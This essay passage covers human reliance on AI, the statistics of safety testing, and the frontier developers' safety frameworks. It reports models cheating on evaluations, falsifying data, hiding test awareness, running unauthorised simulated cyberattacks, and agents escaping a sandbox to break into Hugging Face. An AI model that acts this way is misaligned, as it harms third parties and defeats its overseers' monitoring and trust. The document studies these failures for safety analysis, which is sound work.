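Links to sources can help people judge an AI's answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study in which sources led people to reject more wrong answers. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites another in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. A link is therefore useful mainly to someone who opens it and reads the relevant passage.

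Showing people an AI's confidence has a similar limit. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy without improving their decisions. Among answers with the same score, people still couldn't tell which were wrong. People also rely less on a chatbot when it expresses doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". This helps only if the chatbot expresses doubt more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

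Other researchers use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer. For example, a doctor may have to enter her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This reduces over-reliance but takes effort, and it can make people reject good advice along with bad. Palod and colleagues cite a study that tested several such measures with language models. The measures reduced over-reliance but did not make people's reliance more appropriate.

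A trial with a newer model had better results. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the suggestions. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three families of language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

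The traffic light probably helped doctors see which cases deserved their attention, although the trial didn't test it separately from the benchmark figure. Its reliability depends on the models behind it. If all three share the first model's mistake, the light will be green and the doctor will get no warning of the error.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong answers

A person may get poor results with an AI system because she follows it too often, or because she follows it about as often as she should but on the wrong occasions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to separate these problems.

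One method for measuring how well a person relies on an AI starts with the cases where they disagree, because her choice of whom to follow matters only then. Her reliance level is the share of those cases in which she chooses the AI's answer. The method compares her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right. Reliance loss is how much worse the ideal decision-maker would do if required to follow the AI exactly as often as the person does. The rest of the person's shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when the AI is more likely to be right than she is.

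Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 100 scans, and exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 54 of the 60 sharp scans but only 6 of the 40 blurry ones. If the radiologist follows the AI on the sharp scans and ignores it on the blurry ones, she makes 88 correct decisions, compared with 60 if she always follows it.

| Radiologist | Follows the AI | Correct decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
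|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | On all 60 sharp scans | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna | On 60 scans chosen at random | 52 | 0 | 36 |
| Ben | On all 60 sharp scans and 30 blurry ones | 67 | 21 | 0 |

Anna follows the AI exactly as often as she should but still does worse than if she had always followed it. She needs to learn that it is less reliable on blurry scans. Ben already knows where it is strongest, but he should follow it less often.

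When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with questions from a law school admission test, they found that participants relied on the AI slightly too much. This caused very little of their loss, which came mostly from following the AI on the wrong questions (discrimination loss). In a hotel-review task, people had almost nothing to add because the AI was so much better at it. Telling participants how accurate the AI was reduced their discrimination loss more than highlighting words in the reviews did.

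This method also avoids a problem with the strict definition of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis use. Under that definition, a doctor over-relies if she accepts an answer that had a 99% chance of being right but turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues judge her choice by what she could have known. But their method requires researchers to record people's own answers before showing them the AI's, and to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker could have done, and few hospitals or firms collect such data.

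### Three policies for everyday use

Nobody can estimate p separately for every answer, so people need a habit that approximates the checking rule. One option is to trust a system according to its track record on a class of tasks. *research finds ai users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to llms* (2026) quotes Shaw and Nave as saying that deferring to AI is "not inherently irrational", since a system that is statistically better than the user could give better results. The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when people worked with a stronger AI support this view.

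A good track record takes longer to establish than most people expect. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.2%, the programmer needs to see about 70 correct answers in a row. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had seen only ten. The programmer also has to choose the class of problems carefully, because a good record on common problems is weak evidence about rare ones, and a new version of the model may behave differently.

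Others would verify every output. Courts expect this of lawyers who cite cases, and in 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. The checking rule supports this expectation because looking up a case takes minutes and reliably shows whether it exists, while an invented one can damage a client. Verifying every output makes little sense for low-stakes answers that are nearly always right, and people who check hundreds of them may stop paying attention.

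A user can also decide in advance which kinds of answer to accept and which to check, then spot-check the ones she accepts. Vaccaro and colleagues favour dividing the work in advance so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. But they found just three experiments that had tried this, and the average gain of 0.22 standard deviations wasn't statistically significant.

Suppose the programmer gets 200 answers a month. Of these, 160 are routine, with a 1% chance of error, and 40 are unusual, with a 15% chance. As before, checking an answer takes 5 minutes and catches any error, and a missed error wastes 120 minutes.

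| Policy | Minutes spent checking | Expected minutes lost to missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 912 | 912 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Check only unusual answers | 200 | 192 | 392 |
| Check unusual answers and one in ten routine ones | 280 | 173 | 453 |

If she treats all 200 answers as one class, her track record will lead her to accept everything, because the overall error rate of 3.8% is below her 4.2% threshold. That would take more than twice as much of her time as separating routine answers from unusual ones. Spot checks take her another hour a month while nothing changes. But if an update raises the error rate on routine answers to 6%, spot checks give her a 63% chance of finding a mistake within a month and 86% within two. Without them, she would go on losing about 19 hours a month until she learned of enough errors in other ways.

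For most regular users, delegation with spot checks is the best of these policies, although the case for it rests more on this arithmetic than on experiments. Someone who asks only a few questions a year will never see enough answers to judge how reliable the AI is, so they should check any answer that could do serious harm if it were wrong.

### A short procedure

1. Before asking, decide what a missed error would cost, including the cost to other people. If it would cost almost nothing, accept the answer.
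2. If the stakes are high, write down a provisional answer before reading the AI's.
3. Find a check that doesn't depend on the same model, such as running the code, opening the cited source or asking a specialist. Estimate how long it takes and what share of errors it would catch.
4. Divide the cost of the check by the loss from a missed error, then by the share of errors the check catches. Check if the chance of error is above the result, or if there is no track record for that kind of question.
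5. If no good check exists and a mistake would be serious, don't act on the answer alone.
6. Keep a note of the errors found for each kind of task, spot-check some of the answers accepted without review, and start the record again when the model changes.

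## Can tests and estimates bear the weight put on them?

The programmer needs about 70 correct answers in a row before she can be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below 4.2%. Developers of frontier models must do the same kind of calculation for much rarer and worse failures. An expected-value calculation needs a credible estimate of the chance of failure, and a capability threshold needs a test that reliably detects the capability. People who plan for deep uncertainty doubt that anyone has either. Whether they are right depends on the failure in question and on how closely the test resembles real use.

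### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n when that bound is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total, with no second failure.

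At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an insurer with 10,000 claims a year would have about one failure a year, while a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day would fail 10,000 times a day. Testing alone cannot practically confirm that a system meets the strictest limits. Confirming US aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. The software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point about safety-critical software in 1993.

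OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an unusually large test. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra continue each one in a simulation. A monitoring system found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, such as using a password without permission, and none at the highest level, where the misbehaviour is part of a broader plan. By the 3/n rule, the rate at the highest level could be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks, and this bound covers only misbehaviour that the monitor can recognise.

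### Why the rule flatters AI systems

The rule assumes that every trial is drawn independently from the conditions the system will face in use. Testers of AI systems often write a few hundred scenarios and run each one many times. Suppose 30,000 trials without a failure consist of 300 scenarios with 100 runs each. If the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, the tester effectively has 300 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.01%. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 600 independent ones, and the bound is 0.5%.

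Small changes in conditions can matter just as much. Before Astra's release, Apollo Research tested it on a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, or 0.17%. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. Those runs put an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate, less than a tenth of the rate without the explanation. Someone who had seen only those runs would have been confident of a figure that was too low for users who don't explain the harm.

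The rule is even less reliable against attackers, because they look for the inputs that make a system fail. An update to the model also resets the count.

### One model, three scores

Even the choice of what to count as a success can change a result beyond recognition. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

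| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. By the first figure, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. By the third, it would have been far ahead of both. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

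The right way to count cheating depends on the decision. A firm that wants to know whether Sol can finish long programming jobs should count cheating as failure, since it would have no use for the result. A security team that wants to know whether Sol could break out of its test environment should count successful cheating as evidence that it could.

METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That was a reasonable use of the available evidence, but the conclusion no longer rested mainly on METR's own measurement.

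Models other than Sol also try to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat in cyber tests. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked.

Scores also depend on how much time and computing power the tester allows. AISI has shown that raising the usual limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the frontier seems to move. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in every completed run, with a median time of 42.6 hours. A tester who stopped each run after 40 hours would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures.

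### Models that recognise a test

A test of a model's behavior is less useful if the model acts differently when it suspects it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment on training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered that reasoning to make models more aware of the test, and more common when they made models less aware. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

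The problem has grown since. When Apollo tested Astra at a high reasoning setting, the model wrote in 41.1% of samples that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it said that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

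The size of the resulting error depends on the share of tests the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure 0.5%, which is close enough to the true rate for many decisions. If it recognises 99% of them, testers will measure 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate. The figures for Astra would be only moderately worrying if a model always wrote down its suspicions and was equally likely to recognise any test. Neither is safe to assume, and the tests with the most serious temptations may also be the most artificial, and so the easiest to recognise.

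OpenAI partly checked for this in its simulation of employees' coding tasks. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. So awareness that the models put into words doesn't explain Astra's better record.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not always say so in words. In another test, OpenAI told models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain keywords. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra managed this 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model with that much control over its written reasoning could leave out its suspicion, though OpenAI's result doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted.

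### Exam scores and laboratory work

Nobody can run a realistic test of whether a model would help someone release a dangerous virus, so testers measure something related. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes three ways to do this. A developer can compare the new model's scores with those of a model already judged safe. It can test the model on a bottleneck, an ability that experts think most would-be attackers lack, such as practical laboratory skill. Or it can have people attempt a harmless simulation of a large part of the threat, with and without the model. The later methods cost more but depend on fewer assumptions.

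Different tests can also give very different impressions. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, a written exam on practical laboratory problems, according to results published in April 2025. From June to August 2025, Hong and co-authors ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, published in February 2026. Half could use language models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. They attempted a series of laboratory tasks that stood in for part of the work of producing a virus. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

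A developer that relied on the exam could easily have overestimated how much a model would help a beginner, because knowing the answer to a written question is different from being able to keep cells alive for weeks.

But the trial is weak evidence that the models were safe. The two percentages correspond to four and five people. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, which would nearly double the success rate. The trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Participants with language models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that participants with language models were about 1.4 times as successful as those without, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

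The trial also used models from mid-2025. A company that cites it to justify releasing a model built in late 2026 would be assuming that more than a year of progress made no difference to beginners in a laboratory.

### Two tests of Astra

OpenAI argued for releasing Astra partly on the basis of its trap test, in which the model never attacked a forbidden target. AISI also tested Astra before release, in a different simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they depend on, in 29.2% of runs. The attacks were simulated, so nobody was harmed.

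| | OpenAI's trap test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | The hardest problems in a hacking benchmark | Difficult hacking problems on which earlier attempts had failed |
| Forbidden target | Two services planted in the test's own infrastructure | Open-source software on a simulated internet |
| Safeguards | Not blocking anything | Cyber classifiers off |
| What counted | A substantial attempt | A completed attack |
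| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The two tests differ even on which model is worse. One possible reason is that Sol failed at attacks that Astra was able to finish, and only AISI's figure depends on finishing them. That can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activities in general more often than Sol.

Training is another possible explanation. OpenAI built its trap after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it says it didn't train Astra on such traps. But it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so Astra may have learned to leave the infrastructure around a test alone without learning to leave strangers' software alone. When OpenAI announced the result, it cautioned that its figures describe test conditions, not normal use. Eight days later it added a warning to the system card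 that the absence of attacks on two planted services was limited evidence about other tasks.

The instructions made an even larger difference than the choice of model. The system card reports that AISI found 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits. When AISI made the limits more explicit, the number fell to 2 in 500, or 0.4%. The 12% figure is well below 29.2%, perhaps because the two come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting.

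AISI's main reservation about its result is that Astra often suspected, sometimes correctly, that it was in a simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that nothing was real, the 29.2% would be weak evidence of what it would do on real networks. But according to the system card, models from other developers have taken forbidden actions in real incidents after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated. AISI had its own incident in 2026 while testing seven models with live internet access and classifiers off. Agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of the 122 runs. These incidents don't establish what Astra would do, but they make it hard to dismiss AISI's result just because Astra suspected a simulation.

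### Can experts fill the gap?

When tests can't answer a question, decision-makers usually ask experts, whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to check that accuracy. Each expert first answers seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, by giving a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Experts score well primarily if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they should, and secondarily if those ranges are narrow. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who score well and can give none to those who score badly.

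A well-calibrated expert will miss about one of ten seed questions. The chance that she misses four or more is 1.3%, so an expert who does is almost certainly overconfident. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke published a review of 33 studies, in which weighting experts by performance usually gave better predictions than weighting them equally.

The weight given to each expert can change the decision. Suppose three experts put the chance of a hidden fault in the insurer's agent at 5%, 10% and 30%. With equal weights, the average is 15%, and the insurer should run a trial. If the third expert did badly on the seed questions and gets no weight, the average of the other two is 7.5%, and the insurer should deploy fully.

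The insurer can write good seed questions about claims software because it has records of earlier software that failed. But there are no past catastrophes caused by AI to ask about, and an expert who predicts benchmark scores well may have no special insight into pandemics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, ran a tournament with questions about both the near future and long-term risk. It later found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on the near-future questions and how much long-term risk they expected. If so, Cooke's weights would do little to settle the disagreement about catastrophe.

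Even near-term forecasts have a poor record. In the same tournament, experts on AI gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with excellent general records gave 2.3%. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. In another of the institute's studies, most specialists in biology and biosecurity expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. AI had apparently done so before the study came out. The median specialist also thought that this ability would raise the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, an estimate that nobody can check against experience.

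AISI made a similar mistake with better information. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a test it had built itself. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported in December. A configuration error may partly explain the surprise, since it gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

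AI has often achieved higher test scores, sooner, than experts expected. Hong and co-authors' trial is a reason not to assume automatically that AI will also cause more harm, sooner, than they expect.

### Decisions that weak evidence can support

A few successes are enough to show that a model has an ability. After 12 successes in 12 attempts, AISI can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. That is ample reason to trigger safeguards, but it doesn't prove that the model could break into any well-defended company, because the test network had no human defenders and the model's safeguards were off.

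In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against reading too much into the test. He still urged organisations to repair flaws within hours and disconnect systems that don't need the internet. This was sensible, because those steps would be worth taking even if the test had exaggerated the danger several times over.

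The insurer can also manage with rough figures. It plans to deploy the agent if the agent passes its test, assuming that the test catches 80% of faulty agents. Suppose engineers measured this by planting faults in 20 agents, and the test caught 16. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 56% to 94%. But full deployment is still the best choice as long as the test catches more than 54%, so the insurer can go ahead if real faults are about as easy to catch as planted ones. It can also count errors after deployment and withdraw the agent if there are too many.

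None of this helps a developer that wants to claim that a catastrophic failure is rarer than one in a million uses. It would need 3 million independent trials without such a failure, under realistic conditions, with a model that couldn't tell it was being tested. No expert panel has a track record that could replace those trials. An expected-value calculation that depends on such a figure therefore reflects the developer's assumptions. If the developer published the model's weights based on that calculation, it couldn't undo the release if those assumptions proved wrong.

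The developer or its customers can instead choose terms of use that depend less on the figure. Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs with explicit limits in AISI's simulation, so its true rate there could plausibly be as high as 1.3%. This result gives a firm good reason to spell out the limits whenever it assigns Astra a security task, but little reason to let Astra work unmonitored on the open internet.

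## Do commitments hold when keeping them is costly?

A developer that can't prove a catastrophe is unlikely can still promise to hold a model back if the test results are bad. But it can usually rewrite that promise, and it will most want to when it has the most to lose by keeping it.

### Holding back alone

Suppose two competing developers each have a new model whose safeguards aren't ready. If both wait, or both release, they split the market and earn 10 each. If only one releases, it earns 15 and the other earns 5. Each early release also costs each developer an expected 4, because it could cause an accident that brings lawsuits and public anger against the whole industry.

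| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 1, B gets 11 |
| A releases early | A gets 11, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B each get 1 more by releasing early, whatever the other does. So both release early and get 2 each, although each would have got 10 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait changes A's choice only if breaking it would reduce A's payoff by more than 1, for example through lost customers or staff.

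The outcome also depends on how dangerous the developers think an early release is. If each expected to lose 6 from it instead of 4, both would wait even without a promise. The payoffs in the table don't include harm to outsiders, so the developers may release early even when the public would lose far more than they gain.

### Learning or evasion

A company may change its rule because it has learned something or because it wants to avoid the burden of following it. The insurer planned to return refusals to its staff if customers appealed against more than 5% of them in a month. Suppose the rate reaches 6% in March, and the manager proposes raising the limit to 8% because a storm has led to unusually contentious claims.

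She could be right, and her colleagues can consider when she proposed the change and whether anyone can test her reason. If she had proposed it in January, she couldn't have known that it would rescue the agent. If the storm is to blame, customers should also be appealing more often against refusals by human staff. It also matters who approves the change, since a director who gains nothing from the agent will judge it more fairly than the manager who bought it.

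Her colleagues should also ask whether the new rule is stricter. People seldom tighten a rule to suit themselves, so a looser one deserves more suspicion. But loosening a rule can correct a real mistake, and a company can tighten a rule without giving anything up if the rule won't apply for years.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with a version without this promise. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent advocate of if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

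| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training and release | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards specified in advance | For two levels beyond current abilities | For the next level only |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automating AI research | Replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | Fit two years of AI progress into one |
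| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals |

The old promise always had an exception, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic didn't correct the many readers who took the promise as binding.

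Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, the company had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, Anthropic might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards on its own. It cited RAND researchers, who consider the highest of their security levels, Level 5, "currently not possible".

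These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. Ambiguous test results explain why Anthropic couldn't persuade other companies and governments to act at its thresholds, but not why it had to drop its own promise. In unclear cases, it had added the safeguards anyway. The RAND example is also weaker than it looks, since Anthropic turned Level 4 into a recommendation too.

The main reason is therefore the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, less responsible developers would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, so outsiders can't use it to decide which developers should go ahead.

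Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to withdraw the promise, but came to see it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had left the promise in its policy and honoured it. If it had left the promise in and later used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to claim that its model added little risk, even if that was false. The old policy had already given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. They conclude that it was better to withdraw the promise openly and publish more about the risks.

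They also describe what the public lost, since a pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to give up revenue. Calling the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report while continuing to release models won't have the same effect. Williams and Freund worry less about this than other critics do, partly because they never thought a pause was likely.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he also says it "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and that this makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He calls the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

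His charge is fair even if the new policy is better than the old one. People may have joined Anthropic, or argued against regulating it, because they believed it would stop. And if breaking a promise does a company little harm, there is less reason to trust its next one. Investors have since valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so the broken promise doesn't seem to have hurt it much with them.

The tests for telling learning from evasion give a mixed result. Anthropic changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels, but after they had clearly approached some thresholds. The company explained its reasons in detail. Under the old rules, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, so nobody outside the company's structure had a vote. The new policy keeps every existing safeguard and adds reporting,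 but weakens what Anthropic promises to do later.

The new threshold for AI research deserves the most suspicion. Anthropic removed the level it would have reached first, along with the duty to explain at that level how it had made the risk acceptable. Overall, Anthropic had learned that its promise was too hard to keep alone, but not that the danger was smaller.

The policy has kept changing. Anthropic records in its public log that Version 3.2, in April, gave the trust a say in outside reviews. It also records that it had met two of its published safety goals by 2 April. One of these, launching research projects on unusually strong security, took less than six weeks, which suggests that the goal was either nearly complete when Anthropic set it or not very demanding. The company replaced it with more detailed goals.

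Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments about competitors. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company that changes its thresholds this often may be learning quickly, but outsiders can't plan much around a promise that lasts only a few months.

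The policy still has some force. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its planned stock market listing. Such an announcement could worry investors, so the timing is mildly reassuring. It would be more reassuring if the activated part required the company to do something it would rather have avoided.

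### OpenAI's framework and its preparedness team

OpenAI loosened parts of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, shortly before they began to matter. It stopped tracking persuasion, one of the dangers in the original version of December 2023, and added a clause that lets it relax its requirements in response to a rival. Three months later, it treated a model as High in biology for the first time.

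OpenAI announced another revision on 18 August 2026, eleven days after concluding that Astra might be Critical. The timing was poor because the rule already applied to Astra, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter practices than before. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

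OpenAI's reason for the revision is also credible. In The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Sam Altman said that the older frameworks focused on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to how companies develop them. The most serious incident of the summer did happen during testing, before any release. The August revision therefore looks more like learning than evasion, though it came late. OpenAI also released Astra before publishing a new framework, so outsiders couldn't compare the old rule with the new one in time for the comparison to matter.

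The dispute about the team that applied the framework is harder to judge. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, as part of "streamlining" before a stock market listing. OpenAI denied it. The newspaper hadn't withdrawn its report by 18 August, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Engadget corrected its version and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), adding that it understood the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

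Both sides agree that separate leaders are responsible for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, and that they all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin objected that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. Jain may have one, but she also oversees much else. Specialists may understand each danger better, while a central team is more likely to notice a model that is only moderately worrying in each area but alarming overall. Neither arrangement breaks a promise in the framework, so the episode is weak evidence of evasion.

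### What OpenAI gave up

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters.

OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved, but the incident and the evidence about Astra led it to slow down. It immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and restarted them one at a time as it checked them. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that the company had also paused a quarter of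 its production engineering projects so the engineers could work on security.

In September, after another incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since said that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

These pauses are evidence that developers will sometimes accept a loss for the sake of safety, but weaker evidence that rules written in advance make them stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development as its framework required, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Even then, OpenAI halted only part of the work. The other pauses followed incidents, and a company whose agents have just attacked another firm has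 selfish reasons to stop, because a second attack could be ruinous. In the example of the two developers, such an incident might raise the expected loss from going ahead from 4 to 6, which would make waiting the better choice even without a promise.

OpenAI's decision in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, because no accident forced it. The model didn't stay reliably enough within its authorisation, but CBS News reports that it was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult, which Jain calls "laziness". OpenAI held back an improvement that customers would have noticed and paid for.

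The cost was still limited. OpenAI was already selling the first Astra, and Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions that GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November, so the company lost about two months' sales of an upgrade. Jain said OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for safety. Unless OpenAI publishes that standard, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed or OpenAI lowered it.

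### Shared thresholds

Developers could escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to wait together. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise as their safeguards improve.

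OpenAI wants to base common AI safety limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the company's scores on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed their strongest abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not pass it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

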